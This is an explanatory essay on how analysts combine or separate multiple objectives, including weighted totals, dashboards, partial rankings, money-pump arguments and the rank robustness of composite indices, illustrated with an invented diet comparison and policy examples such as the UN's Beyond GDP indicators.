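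The problem can get worse as people pass a number on. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews with people involved in the UK debate over a minimum price for alcohol. Many felt that advocates had not conveyed how uncertain the main model's results were. One academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted some acknowledgement that the figures came from a model. The people responsible for communicating the results knew about this danger and said it was hard to avoid.

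Manski's argument supports reporting ranges more directly than it supports reporting objectives separately. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, he complained that experts had acknowledged the pandemic's uncertainties in words but had not measured them well, and he wanted better numbers rather than fewer. An analyst can put a range around a total without separating the objectives, and reporting them separately does not prevent each score from being too exact.

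Separate columns help readers see where a range comes from. Under the two sets of weights that favour harm and effort, the vegan diet's total runs from 24 to 74. That whole range comes from the weights, so more nutrition research would not narrow it, though a reader who saw only the range might hope it would. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) makes the related argument that admitting uncertainty in American climate debates should help people talk productively but will not remove their disagreements about values.

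In *Keep It Complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy, argues that experts should resist pressure to give a single definitive recommendation. Instead, they should give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable conclusions and the assumptions behind each, including value judgements. He cites a survey of 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. The individual studies often gave narrow ranges, but their results differed so much that together they offered policymakers no clear consensus.

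For the diet table, an analyst could write conditional advice for people who count a point of health risk and a point of effort equally. If a point of harm counts for more than 3.2 times as much as either, the vegan diet comes first. If it counts for less than that but more than zero, the reduced-meat diet comes first. This advice uses weighted totals, which Stirling's approach permits as long as analysts report the weights with the verdict, so that a reader who rejects the weights knows the verdict no longer applies.

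### Who should supply the weights

Many people who prefer separate reporting want experts to supply the facts and the people affected to supply the weights. A nutritionist knows more than most people about iron deficiency, but has no special knowledge of how much inconvenience a person should accept for a hen's welfare. Separate reporting also makes it clear who is responsible, because a minister who uses separate results to choose between two policies cannot claim that the experts made the choice.

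Under a 2021 European Union regulation, national health agencies jointly assess the clinical evidence on certain new medicines, but their reports may not contain value judgements or conclusions about a medicine's overall added value. Each country draws those conclusions for itself. *Epistemological Tensions in the EU HTA Joint Clinical Assessment*, whose subtitle calls judgement-free evaluation an illusion, points out that even researchers who conclude that one treatment is superior to another accept some risk of being wrong, conventionally 5 per cent. Clinical trials cannot show how much risk is acceptable.

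The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because scientists never have conclusive proof, they must decide how much evidence is enough before they accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

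Decision-makers sometimes tell the scientists of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) that they want to know whether something is safe, not how likely it is to be safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* states that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once somebody has defined that level, the scientists can give a plain verdict. The same arrangement would work for weights, so the division of labour allows a single score as long as the experts do not choose its weights by themselves.

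The division is least convincing when the harm falls on someone other than the person choosing. A reader of the diet table decides how much weight to give their own effort, but also how much to give harm that falls mostly on animals and other people. Hens and people not yet born cannot supply weights. An analyst may know no better than the reader how much a hen's suffering matters, but probably has less to gain from giving it a low weight.

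### Thirty-one indicators and no headline figure

Governments faced the same choice when they asked the United Nations for measures of progress to use alongside gross domestic product (GDP). *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposed 31 separate indicators, including healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness and the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect that data.

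The experts thought a dashboard helps governments find specific weaknesses and act on them. But if some indicators improve while others get worse, it cannot show whether a country is better off overall. GDP's narrowness is a fault, but they thought it was also a strength, because it produces one figure that is easy to communicate and compare. So they wanted a few headline figures alongside the dashboard. At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, co-chair Nora Lustig said a single companion number to GDP could help shift public debate and policymaking beyond economic output.

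The experts also saw difficulties in combining measures into a headline figure. Combining income and inequality, for example, requires a judgement about how much inequality a society should tolerate. There is no universally agreed method, and different assumptions can give markedly different results. But the experts saw an advantage in having to choose weights, because it makes the trade-offs explicit. They could not agree on any headline figure and described two possible ones instead.

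The simpler measure would start with household income per person, then raise it if inequality was below a fixed reference level and lower it if inequality was above that level. The broader measure would also reduce the figure for poor results in areas such as health and the environment. Suppose a country has a household income of $20,000 per person, and loses 10 per cent for inequality and then 5 per cent for poor health. Its adjusted figure is $17,100. If the inequality penalty were 20 per cent, the figure would be $15,200. A country with $16,000 and no penalties would rank below the first country under the smaller inequality penalty, but above it under the larger one.

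The experts found drawbacks in every way of setting such penalties. Statistical methods that derive weights from patterns in the data leave the value judgements implicit. Equal weights, which the UN's Human Development Index uses, are easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". Consulting experts or the public makes the judgements explicit, but the answers depend on how the organisers frame the questions and whom they listen to. Weights based on people's own preferences are hard to measure, and nobody has yet estimated them for many areas of life. The group suggested that the UN consider setting up a scientific committee to continue the work. UNU-CPR, the United Nations University's policy research centre, attributes this recommendation to the task's complexity and "inherently political nature".

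Governments and other interested parties have since divided along the same lines. More than 160 of them submitted views during the summer, and a summary paper in September reported that some wanted no headline number, others wanted a few, and others wanted one composite index (United Nations, 2026). The talks resumed in November and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

Money is one reason the choice is political. At the launch, a group of middle-income countries said the new measures should help determine who gets access to development finance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand thought other measures already served this purpose. If lenders adopted a headline figure, a change in its weights could make a country lose access to a cheap loan.

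Researchers disagree too. Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed published reactions to the report, found that some commentators thought only a composite index could compete with GDP, while others thought that reducing well-being to one figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP. *Progressing Beyond GDP towards a Multidimensional Living Standards Index* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an integrated headline measure. In *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition*, Earth4All also urged the experts to create an overall index, but warned against simple weighted averages. In an average, good schools can offset filthy air, so the total may hide a serious weakness.

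*Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (2026), by Brosio and Giovannini, who was one of the UN group's experts, shows why a composite is attractive. Between 2010 and 2023, GDP per person grew by 25 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in the European Union. But on a well-being index from the European Commission's research service, the EU gained 9.5 points and the United States 1.2. A table of 31 comparisons could not challenge GDP so briefly. However, readers who see only the two totals cannot tell how much the result depends on the index's weights.

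The United Kingdom reports headline measures of national well-being without combining them into a single score. Its Office for National Statistics publishes 59 measures every year and seven headline measures every quarter, according to *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). This avoids numerical weights but still draws more attention to the seven measures, which are published four times as often as the other 52.

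### Product labels and health programmes

ISO 14044 is an international standard for life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. When a company uses such a study to claim publicly that its product is better than, or equal to, a competitor's, the standard does not allow it to weight different types of impact against each other. The study must compare the products one type of impact at a time, because weights express value choices, on which people and societies differ. The rule also prevents a company from searching for weights that favor its own product.

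The European Commission's Environmental Footprint method combines 16 types of impact, such as climate change, water use and toxicity to people, into a single weighted score. Analysts divide each impact by the world average per person, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Climate change gets about 21 per cent of the total weight, more than twice as much as any other category. The Commission's researchers derived the weights from surveys of the public and of specialists, then reduced them for impacts that scientists cannot yet measure reliably. Toxicity therefore counts for little partly because it is hard to measure, not because people consider it unimportant. A shopper can compare two scores in seconds, but is unlikely to guess that the weights reflect both how important each impact is and how reliably it can be measured.

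Health economists use both approaches. A cost-consequence analysis lists a programme's costs and each of its effects in separate rows. A cost-utility analysis converts the health effects into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and reports the cost of each one gained. Suppose a programme to prevent falls among older people costs £400 per person. For each participant, it gains 0.02 QALYs on average and saves relatives ten hours of care. The cost per QALY is £400 ÷ 0.02 = £20,000, which does not include the hours of care saved. A cost-consequence analysis would list those hours in a separate row.

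The table is less useful to a health service that must choose between preventing falls and buying a cancer drug, because the drug prevents no falls. Both can be compared in QALYs. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence normally wants a cost per QALY for new medicines, but accepts cost-consequence analysis for some public health and social care programmes, whose benefits often go beyond health. Cost per QALY combines several health effects but is still not a complete verdict, because somebody has to decide how much to pay for a QALY.

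### Choosing the columns

Reporting objectives in separate columns avoids having to weight them against each other, but an analyst still has to decide what the columns are. Popa, for example, counts lost enjoyment of food as part of effort. Popa told a reader that this loss seemed to follow the same curve as the other burdens of a diet, and that treating everything as a burden to minimise made the framework more mathematically elegant.

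These reasons concern the shape of the curves, but two things can follow the same curve without mattering equally. Someone might think that the pleasure of eating chicken doesn't matter at all against the bird's suffering, but that the extra expense of a vegan diet for a poor family matters a great deal. If both are combined in one column for effort, that person cannot weight them differently.

Splitting a column creates a different problem if readers treat every column as equally important. Suppose one analyst divides effort into three columns, one for money and time, one for social friction, and one for lost enjoyment. Another analyst keeps effort as one column but divides harm into the six kinds that Popa names. For simplicity, each new column has the same scores as the original.

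| Columns, all counted equally | Omnivorous | Reduced-meat | Vegan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, health risk, effort | 50.0 | **38.3** | 56.7 |
| Effort split into three | **34.0** | 39.0 | 74.0 |
| Harm split into six | 62.5 | 36.3 | **27.5** |

For a reader who counts columns, splitting effort into three has the same effect as choosing weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, although the analyst has chosen no weights. Real readers may not count this mechanically, and experiments would have to test whether they do. But real sets of indicators carry the same risk. Of the UN group's 31 indicators, 14 measure current well-being and six measure sustainability and resilience. A journalist who counted how many had improved would give the present more than twice as much weight as the future.

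Merging columns can hide a conflict completely, as in Popa's comparison of pasture-raised beef with factory-farmed chicken. Suppose the two meats are equal on health risk and effort and have these invented scores for harm:

| Type of harm | Pasture-raised beef | Factory-farmed chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Animal suffering | 20 | 90 |
| Greenhouse gas | 100 | 25 |
| Combined, equal weights | 60 | **57.5** |
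| Combined, 0.6 on suffering and 0.4 on gas | **52** | 64 |

Neither meat dominates the other when suffering and gas have separate columns. If the analyst combines them with equal weights, the chicken dominates the beef, because it does less harm and is no worse on anything else. With slightly more weight on suffering, the beef dominates the chicken. The check for dominated options therefore depends on any weights used inside the columns, although it seemed to require none. Even the predominantly animal-based diet might not be dominated if it relied on pasture-raised beef, the omnivorous and reduced-meat diets included factory-farmed chicken, and harm had several columns.

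Even the column for suffering contains a judgement. Popa notes that beef's advantage depends on the assumption that its greenhouse gas emissions don't cause enough wild animal suffering to cancel out the benefit to farmed animals. An analyst who counts only farmed animals makes this assumption by leaving wild animals out.

Defenders of separate reporting can argue that it requires fewer choices than a single score. Both require deciding which objectives to include and how to divide them, but a single score also requires choosing weights. Separate scores also let readers combine them for themselves, whereas readers given only a total cannot recover the scores behind it. With equal weights, scores of 35, 40 and 40 give a total of 38.3, as do scores of 10, 5 and 100.

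By the same reasoning, Popa's harm column should be split into several, because readers cannot break it down either. But Bizikova warns that only small groups of decision-makers and highly engaged people may be able to use dashboards with too many indicators. One solution is to show a few broad columns that readers can expand for details. Readers can also set their own weights, as in the web tool for the index in Eurofound's *Beyond the Twin Transition* (2025), an EU agency report on how member states perform in several areas.

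Explicit weights also protect against the effects of splitting. If effort is split into three columns, a reader who gave it 30 per cent of the weight can give each column 10 per cent, and the totals stay the same as long as the new columns together match the old one. A reader with only a vague sense that every column matters has no such protection. Splitting is therefore a reason to give readers a way to weight the columns, even if the analyst recommends no weights.

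Reporting objectives separately does not bring back an objective that the analyst left out. The EU's footprint score and the German dietary model both omit animal suffering, so readers cannot recover it by regrouping the results. Analysts can reduce the problem by consulting widely on which objectives to include, revising the list and stating what is missing. The UK changed its well-being measures after the COVID-19 pandemic to give more attention to inequality, including unpaid care work. The UN experts warned that no metric can meaningfully represent violations such as torture and forced disappearances, and called for qualitative monitoring alongside the indicators.

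An organisation that prefers a single score can take the same precautions and also publish the components. For example, a donor who rejects GiveWell's published weights can substitute different ones. If the organisation does this, the remaining disagreement is whether readers should see the total or the components first.

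## The case for a partial ranking

An analyst can publish a partial ranking instead of a single total or separate columns. It reports only the comparisons that hold under every reasonable set of weights. In the diet table, for example, the omnivorous diet ranks above the predominantly animal-based diet under any weights. Few readers think every conceivable set of weights is reasonable, and the more sets they rule out, the more pairs the analyst can rank.

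### What all the weights agree on

The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, defends partial rankings with a historical example. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery without needing to agree first on what a perfectly just society would look like. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger place in such a society than Wollstonecraft would. People who weigh economic equity and personal liberty differently can still agree that one arrangement is better than another, and Sen thinks such agreements are enough for many urgent decisions.

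Applied to a table of scores, the idea is to rank one option above another only if it does better under every set of weights that seems reasonable. With only one such set, this rule gives the same ranking as an ordinary weighted total. If every set of positive weights counts as reasonable, the rule ranks one option above another exactly when the first dominates the second.

Suppose a family agrees that health risk and effort deserve equal weight but cannot agree about harm. If the weight on harm is h, the other two objectives get (1 − h) ÷ 2 each, and the totals are:

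animal-based = 75 + 25h

omnivorous = 40 + 30h

reduced-meat = 40 − 5h

vegan = 80 − 70h

The reduced-meat diet beats the omnivorous diet for any h above 0. It beats the vegan diet when 65h is less than 40, which means h is below about 0.62. A daughter who puts the weight on harm at 0.6 and a father who puts it at 0.1 should therefore choose the same diet, without having to agree on the weight. They still disagree about second place, because the omnivorous diet is ahead of the vegan diet when h is below 0.4 and behind it when h is higher. For weights between 0.1 and 0.6, the reduced-meat diet comes first, the animal-based diet comes last, and the omnivorous and vegan diets remain unordered.

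The family might also disagree about how to weigh health risk against effort. In the next table, these two no longer have to get equal weight, and the only requirement is that every objective gets some minimum weight.

| Minimum weight on each objective | Pairs ranked, out of six | Comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 2 | Omnivorous and reduced-meat each beat animal-based |
| 0.2 | 3 | Reduced-meat beats vegan |
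| 0.25 | 5 | Reduced-meat beats omnivorous, and vegan beats animal-based |
| One third | 6 | Omnivorous beats vegan |

An analyst can fill in this table by checking only the most extreme sets of weights. The gap between two diets' totals changes at a constant rate as the weights change, so a diet that beats another at every extreme also beats it everywhere between them. With a minimum weight of 0.2, each extreme puts 0.6 on one objective and 0.2 on each of the others. The reduced-meat diet has a lower total than the vegan diet at all three: 37 to 38 when harm gets the 0.6, 39 to 58 when health risk does, and 39 to 74 when effort does. A small error in the scores could reverse the first result, so a careful analyst would vary the scores as well as the weights.

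Testing too few sets of weights can give a false appearance of agreement. Under weights that emphasise harm (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1), the omnivorous diet totals 64, the vegan diet 24 and the reduced-meat diet 36. Under weights that emphasise effort (0.2, 0.2 and 0.6), the totals are 34, 74 and 39. A new diet that beat both the omnivorous and vegan diets under both sets would need totals below 24 and 34, so it would also beat the reduced-meat diet.

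That is too strong, as a fruit juice example in Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* suggests. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for tastiness. A mixture of apple and orange might be better than either juice alone without being better than pineapple juice, and the same might be true of the other two mixtures. No two rankings can agree on exactly these comparisons, but three can.

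The same thing can happen with diets. Suppose a good canteen makes vegan eating easy, so that the vegan diet scores 10 on harm, 58 on health risk and 25 on effort. It then ranks above the reduced-meat diet under both sets of weights. But if the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so that health risk counts most, the vegan diet totals 49.9 and ranks below the reduced-meat diet, which totals 39.5.

Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and the result can depend on that choice. The reduced-meat diet beats the omnivorous diet if every objective must get a weight of at least 0.25, but not if the minimum is 0.2. An analyst could therefore choose the minimum that gives the verdict they want. But people can usually agree on a range more easily than on a single number, and readers can see how much wider the range would have to be before one option no longer ranked above another.

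### Counting the weights behind each winner

A partial ranking treats a comparison that fails under one set of weights in a thousand the same as one that fails under half of them. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, or SMAA, preserves this difference. A computer draws many sets of weights at random, finds the winner under each and reports the share of sets that each option wins. It can also draw the scores at random to allow for uncertain facts.

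With only three objectives, the shares can be calculated exactly as areas. Every set of three weights that add up to 1 corresponds to a point in a triangle, and each diet scores highest in one region of it. The first row of the table below gives the shares when all points count equally.

| Sets of weights counted | Animal-based | Omnivorous | Reduced-meat | Vegan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the original scores | 0% | 23% | 61% | 16% |
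| All, with every effort score halved | 0% | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| Only those with at least as much weight on harm as on each other objective | 0% | 0% | 52% | 48% |

The reduced-meat diet wins under 61 per cent of the weights. Only someone who thought every set of weights equally likely to be right could conclude from this that it has a 61 per cent chance of being the best diet. Counting the sets equally is itself a value judgement, because it takes a person who cares almost only about effort as seriously as one who cares about all three objectives.

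The result of equal counting also depends on the units. If the analyst halves every effort score but draws weights as before, effort counts for less on average, and the vegan diet overtakes the omnivorous diet. The shares are therefore most useful for showing the effect of a particular value judgement. For example, someone who accepts only that harm deserves at least as much weight as either of the other objectives can rule out the omnivorous diet without choosing numerical weights.

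The French researcher Bernard Roy took a different approach to partial rankings, called outranking, in which weights work more like votes than exchange rates. One option outranks another if the objectives on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, and if it is not so much worse on any other objective as to trigger a veto. If neither option outranks the other, the pair may stay unordered.

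Suppose each objective has one vote, two votes are enough to rank one diet above another, and a deficit of more than 60 points on any objective vetoes that ranking. The vegan diet beats the omnivorous diet on harm and health risk, but it is 90 points worse on effort, so it is vetoed. The omnivorous diet has only one vote against the vegan diet, so the two remain unordered. The reduced-meat diet outranks both. The analyst has to defend the veto threshold as well as the weights, because moving the threshold from 60 to 95 would put the vegan diet above the omnivorous one.

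### Choosing among unbeaten options

People have to choose a diet even if their ranking of diets is incomplete. Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, which no alternative beats. He thinks reason requires only a maximal choice. If every objective must get a weight of at least 0.2, the omnivorous and reduced-meat diets are both maximal, and neither is optimal. A person may choose either, but not the vegan diet, because the reduced-meat diet beats it.

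Sen imagines Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Sen regards this as an answer to the question, not as laziness. The claim that saving Nineveh is at least as good is definitely false, and so is the reverse claim. Ashraf can still see that both rescues are better than many alternatives, which gives him a good reason to attempt one of them.

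Sen calls this kind of incompleteness assertive, meaning that it would survive further thought. Tentative incompleteness might disappear with more information or reflection, but Sen (1997) had already noted in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks. Sen supposes that one was probably better but that the ass could not tell which. Either would have been far better than starving. Similarly, a person still wondering how much a hen's suffering matters can choose a dinner tonight and keep thinking.

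According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, such as one being better or the two being equally good or on a par. For her, being no worse is not enough, so if two diets were incomparable, neither choice could be objectively rational. People often cannot tell whether options are on a par or incomparable, and Sen's rule has the advantage of giving the same result in both cases.

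Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, also explains how a person can do more than pick arbitrarily between options that are on a par. She thinks people can create new reasons by committing to something. Someone torn between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and this can make philosophy the career they have most reason to choose. A person torn between two diets might similarly commit to sparing animals. Nothing requires them to commit, and Chang allows that they may drift into one option instead.

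Creating reasons at will may seem too convenient. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, argues that intentions cannot be reasons, because a decision could then make an unjustified act obligatory. Chang limits the power to create reasons to cases where a person's other reasons are on a par, so nobody can create a reason to commit murder by deciding to. This answers the worst form of the objection, but in those cases a commitment still makes a merely permissible act the one a person has most reason to do, and Broome would deny that a decision can do that.

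Private commitments are of little use to a public body, which has to justify its choices to people with different commitments. Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, proposes fair decision processes instead. Some health ethicists defend substantive criteria, such as cost-effectiveness or special concern for the severely ill, while others emphasise deliberation and public reasoning. Herlitz combines the two by using substantive criteria to exclude some options and, where several incommensurable options remain, a fair decision process to choose among them.

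Boot's example of 1,000 patients shows how this could work. If treating the severe cases is incommensurable with treating the milder ones, a health service could hold public hearings and follow their result. Herlitz thinks it is better to regard such options as incommensurable than as equally good. One advantage is that a small improvement to one option need not settle the choice. If the policies were equally good, a single extra life year for the milder cases would make treating them the better policy, and the hearings would be pointless.

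Herlitz also observes that accepting more incommensurability gives decision-makers more freedom. A rule to maximise life years per dollar usually determines their choice, whereas a ban on sex discrimination only rules out some options. Officials could abuse this freedom by calling every awkward comparison incommensurable. Publishing a range of weights would make that harder, because outsiders could check which options the range leaves unordered.

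### Swapping step by step into something worse

The main objection to choosing any maximal option is that a series of permissible choices can leave a person worse off by their own standards. For example, someone on a vegan diet might use only the two sets of weights that favour harm and effort. They can swap to the reduced-meat diet, and later swap back to the same vegan diet with a delivery fee that adds one point of effort.

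| Diet | Total, weights favouring harm | Total, weights favouring effort |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 24 | 74 |
| Reduced-meat | 36 | 39 |
| Vegan with delivery fee | 24.1 | 74.6 |

The vegan and reduced-meat diets each rank higher under one of the two sets of weights, so Sen's rule permits both swaps. But the person ends up with their original diet and a fee to pay, which is worse under both sets than not swapping. If somebody then charged them a little to cancel the delivery, they could make the same swaps again.

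Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The best-known money pumps exploit people with circular preferences, such as the drinker of tea, coffee and hot chocolate in Morton's example, who would pay for every swap. The diet case is weaker, because nothing forces the person to accept either swap. They might stop at the reduced-meat diet and lose nothing.

They can also avoid the loss by comparing whole plans instead of single steps. Under both sets of weights, swapping twice is worse than never swapping, so the rule forbids it. Keeping the vegan diet and swapping once are both permissible.

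Johan Gustafsson, who also defends following the most likely moral theory, thinks foresight does not solve the problem. He argues that someone who knows about both offers should refuse the first, because swapping cannot lead to anything they prefer to the vegan diet and might lead to the version with the fee. He then uses this precaution to build a more elaborate pump, which works as follows for a person who starts with the vegan diet and knows all four offers in advance.

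| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vegan, one extra point of effort | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Vegan, two extra points of effort | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Reduced-meat | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Reduced-meat, one extra point of effort | The original vegan diet |

The person reasons backwards from the end:

1. At offer 4, the costlier reduced-meat diet and the original vegan diet are unordered, so they might choose either.
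2. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave them with the costlier reduced-meat diet, and it cannot lead to anything better than the ordinary one. As a precaution, they would accept.
3. At offer 2, they are in effect choosing between the vegan diet with two extra points of effort and the reduced-meat diet. These are also unordered, so they might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might therefore cost them two extra points of effort, and it cannot lead to anything better than the vegan diet with one extra point. As a precaution, they accept.

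They now have a costlier version of the diet they could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He adds that a person with complete preferences need not have worked out every comparison in advance, just as a calculator does not store every sum. They only need some way of reaching an answer when they face a choice.

The argument assumes that a person at each offer considers only the options that remain, not the ones they have refused. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that questions whether advanced AI agents must satisfy such axioms, argues that money pumps in general rest on substantive assumptions and that one assumption behind the pump for completeness is probably false.

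Without the assumption about refused options, the person can avoid the pump by resolving never to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they refuse the reduced-meat diet at offer 3, they will not take the costlier version at offer 4, so they will keep the original vegan diet. If they refuse one extra point of effort at offer 1, they will not accept two at offer 2, so refusing the first offer is now safe. The same policy blocks the simpler pair of swaps, because the person will not take the vegan diet with a fee after giving up the same diet without one.

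Gustafsson objects that an option a person has refused is a sunk cost, and that only the options still available should matter. This fairly describes what the policy gives up, since two people with the same values and the same two diets available may have to choose differently because of what they refused last month. But ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice because it prevents waste, and here it would cause waste under every set of weights the person accepts. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against circular ones.

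Broome explains why a past choice can matter without being a reason. On his view, someone who chooses law over music also decides against any worse career in music. Switching to one later would be inconsistent with that decision, unless they repudiate it. People may change their minds, and Broome does not think it is always irrational to end up worse off than one could have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person he finds puzzling is the one who endorses both decisions at the same time. For the diet, this means that a person who sincerely regrets giving up vegan food can accept losing a point of effort as a result of changing their mind, without being irrational.

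Chang's commitments offer less protection. A person who commits to the reduced-meat diet has a new reason to refuse the vegan diet with a fee. But Chang distinguishes commitments from what decision theorists call resolute choices, which bind a person to a plan and can prevent money pumps. A commitment can end a moment after it begins, and someone who drifted into the diet hasn't made a commitment at all.

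The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh points out that some options are worth choosing only if a person sticks with them. Someone who constantly switches between law and music, for example, hardly has a career in either. This is partly true of diets, since someone who changes diet every week never learns the recipes, but not of a fund that moves money between similar programmes.

None of these replies helps much when different people make the choices. Two departments that apply the same partial ranking separately can waste money in the way that GiveWell's two rates of exchange allow, even though each department's choice is permissible. They can avoid this only by comparing their combined plans. However, *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that arguments from small improvements need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that they arguably do so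 only if the underlying ranking is complete.

### When a coin decides

Incomplete rankings cause a different difficulty when people do not know what they will get. A case introduced by the philosopher Caspar Hare can be adapted to diets. A canteen offers two tickets, and a coin toss decides which meals each ticket buys.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Vegan | Reduced-meat |
| Sweetened | Reduced-meat, one point less effort | Vegan, one point less effort |

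The sweetened ticket gives the same chance of each kind of diet and makes both slightly easier, so it seems obviously better. Yet however the coin lands, its result is not better than the plain ticket's. If the coin lands heads, for example, the sweetened ticket gives a slightly easier reduced-meat diet and the plain ticket gives a vegan diet, and these two remain unordered.

Hare thinks a person should "take the sugar", meaning choose the sweetened ticket. The expected totals support this choice under both sets of weights. Under the weights that favour harm, the total is 29.9 for the sweetened ticket and 30 for the plain one. Under the weights that favour effort, the totals are 55.9 for the sweetened ticket and 56.5 for the plain one. An analyst who applies the unanimity rule to expected totals will therefore recommend the sweetened ticket, but one who applies it separately to heads and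 tails will not.

Some philosophers defend the second approach by appealing to full information. The person knows that they would not prefer the sweetened ticket if they learned how the coin had landed. They may therefore have no preference for it now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that people should not always follow what they know about their better-informed selves' preferences. Suppose someone can bet on heads or tails in a coin toss, winning $10 if they are right and losing $20 if they are wrong. A fully informed person would certainly prefer one of the two bets to not betting, but someone who doesn't know how the coin landed should not bet.

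Francis and Gustafsson also give a direct argument, which begins with an apple, an orange and some poison. The apple is better than the poison in every way, so in a gamble between them on a fair coin, it should not matter which side of the coin brings the apple. The same is true of the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles on the roll of a die:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
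| A | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| B | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| C | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| D | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison has swapped places with a fruit. A person should therefore be indifferent between A and B, B and C, and C and D, and so between A and D. A and D both bring poison on a 5 or 6, so those rolls cannot affect the comparison. On the other rolls, the apple and the orange have swapped places. So in a fair gamble between an apple and an orange, it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings which fruit, even if the person cannot rank the two fruits.

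If the same holds for the two diets, swapping heads and tails on the plain ticket makes it neither better nor worse. The sweetened ticket is then better whichever way the coin lands. A critic could reject one of the steps, such as the assumption that indifference carries over from A to D. But that would mean rejecting a principle that seems sound in ordinary gambles, which is a lot to give up to avoid the sweetened ticket.

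A related puzzle concerns Negative Dominance, the principle that a person who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, implies that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two options does not change their order. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) presents Negative Dominance as plausible and proves that it conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

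Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a certain job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between a job paying $100,000 with 55 days and one paying $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss offers $150,000 and 30 days on average, so someone who values money and holidays at a steady rate should prefer the certain job. But that person need not prefer it to either of the jobs in the coin toss.

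The diets have the same structure. A coin toss between the omnivorous and vegan diets has average scores of 40 on harm, 65 on health risk and 55 on effort. The reduced-meat diet scores 35, 40 and 40, so its total is lower than the coin toss's expected total under every set of positive weights, although it does not beat either diet alone under all of them. If all positive weights are reasonable, a person using Sen's rule may choose any of the three diets, but they should not toss a coin between the omnivorous and vegan diets while the reduced-meat diet is available.

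## How much the choice of weights changes the ranking

If every reasonable set of weights gives nearly the same ranking, stating the weights more precisely than is justified does little harm. The diet scores are invented, so they cannot show how common this is. Economists have tested this on real data, most often the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations uses to compare countries on health, education and standard of living.

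### Country rankings that survive any weights

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, tested whether changing the weights in the Human Development Index would reverse the order of each pair of countries. They used the 2004 scores of 177 countries, when the index was a simple average of its three parts. No other weights would reverse the order of 69.7 per cent of the pairs. In these pairs, one country does at least as well as the other on all three parts, so the test is the same as the check for dominated options.

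For the remaining pairs, they measured how far the weights can move away from one third each before the order might reverse. Let A be the leading country's margin at equal weights, and let B be the largest margin the other country could have under any weights. The robustness of the comparison is

r = A ÷ (A + B).

If B is zero, no weights reverse the order and r is 100 per cent. If r is 25 per cent, the order holds as long as every part gets a weight of at least 0.25. About 92 per cent of the pairs had an r of at least 25 per cent.

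The same formula works for the diets. At equal weights, the reduced-meat diet leads the omnivorous diet by 11.7 points. The omnivorous diet has its largest lead, 30 points, when effort gets all the weight.

| Order at equal weights | A | B | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnivorous ahead of animal-based | 33.3 | 0 | 100% |
| Reduced-meat ahead of animal-based | 45.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reduced-meat ahead of vegan | 18.3 | 25 | 42% |
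| Vegan ahead of animal-based | 26.7 | 50 | 35% |
| Reduced-meat ahead of omnivorous | 11.7 | 30 | 28% |
| Omnivorous ahead of vegan | 6.7 | 60 | 10% |

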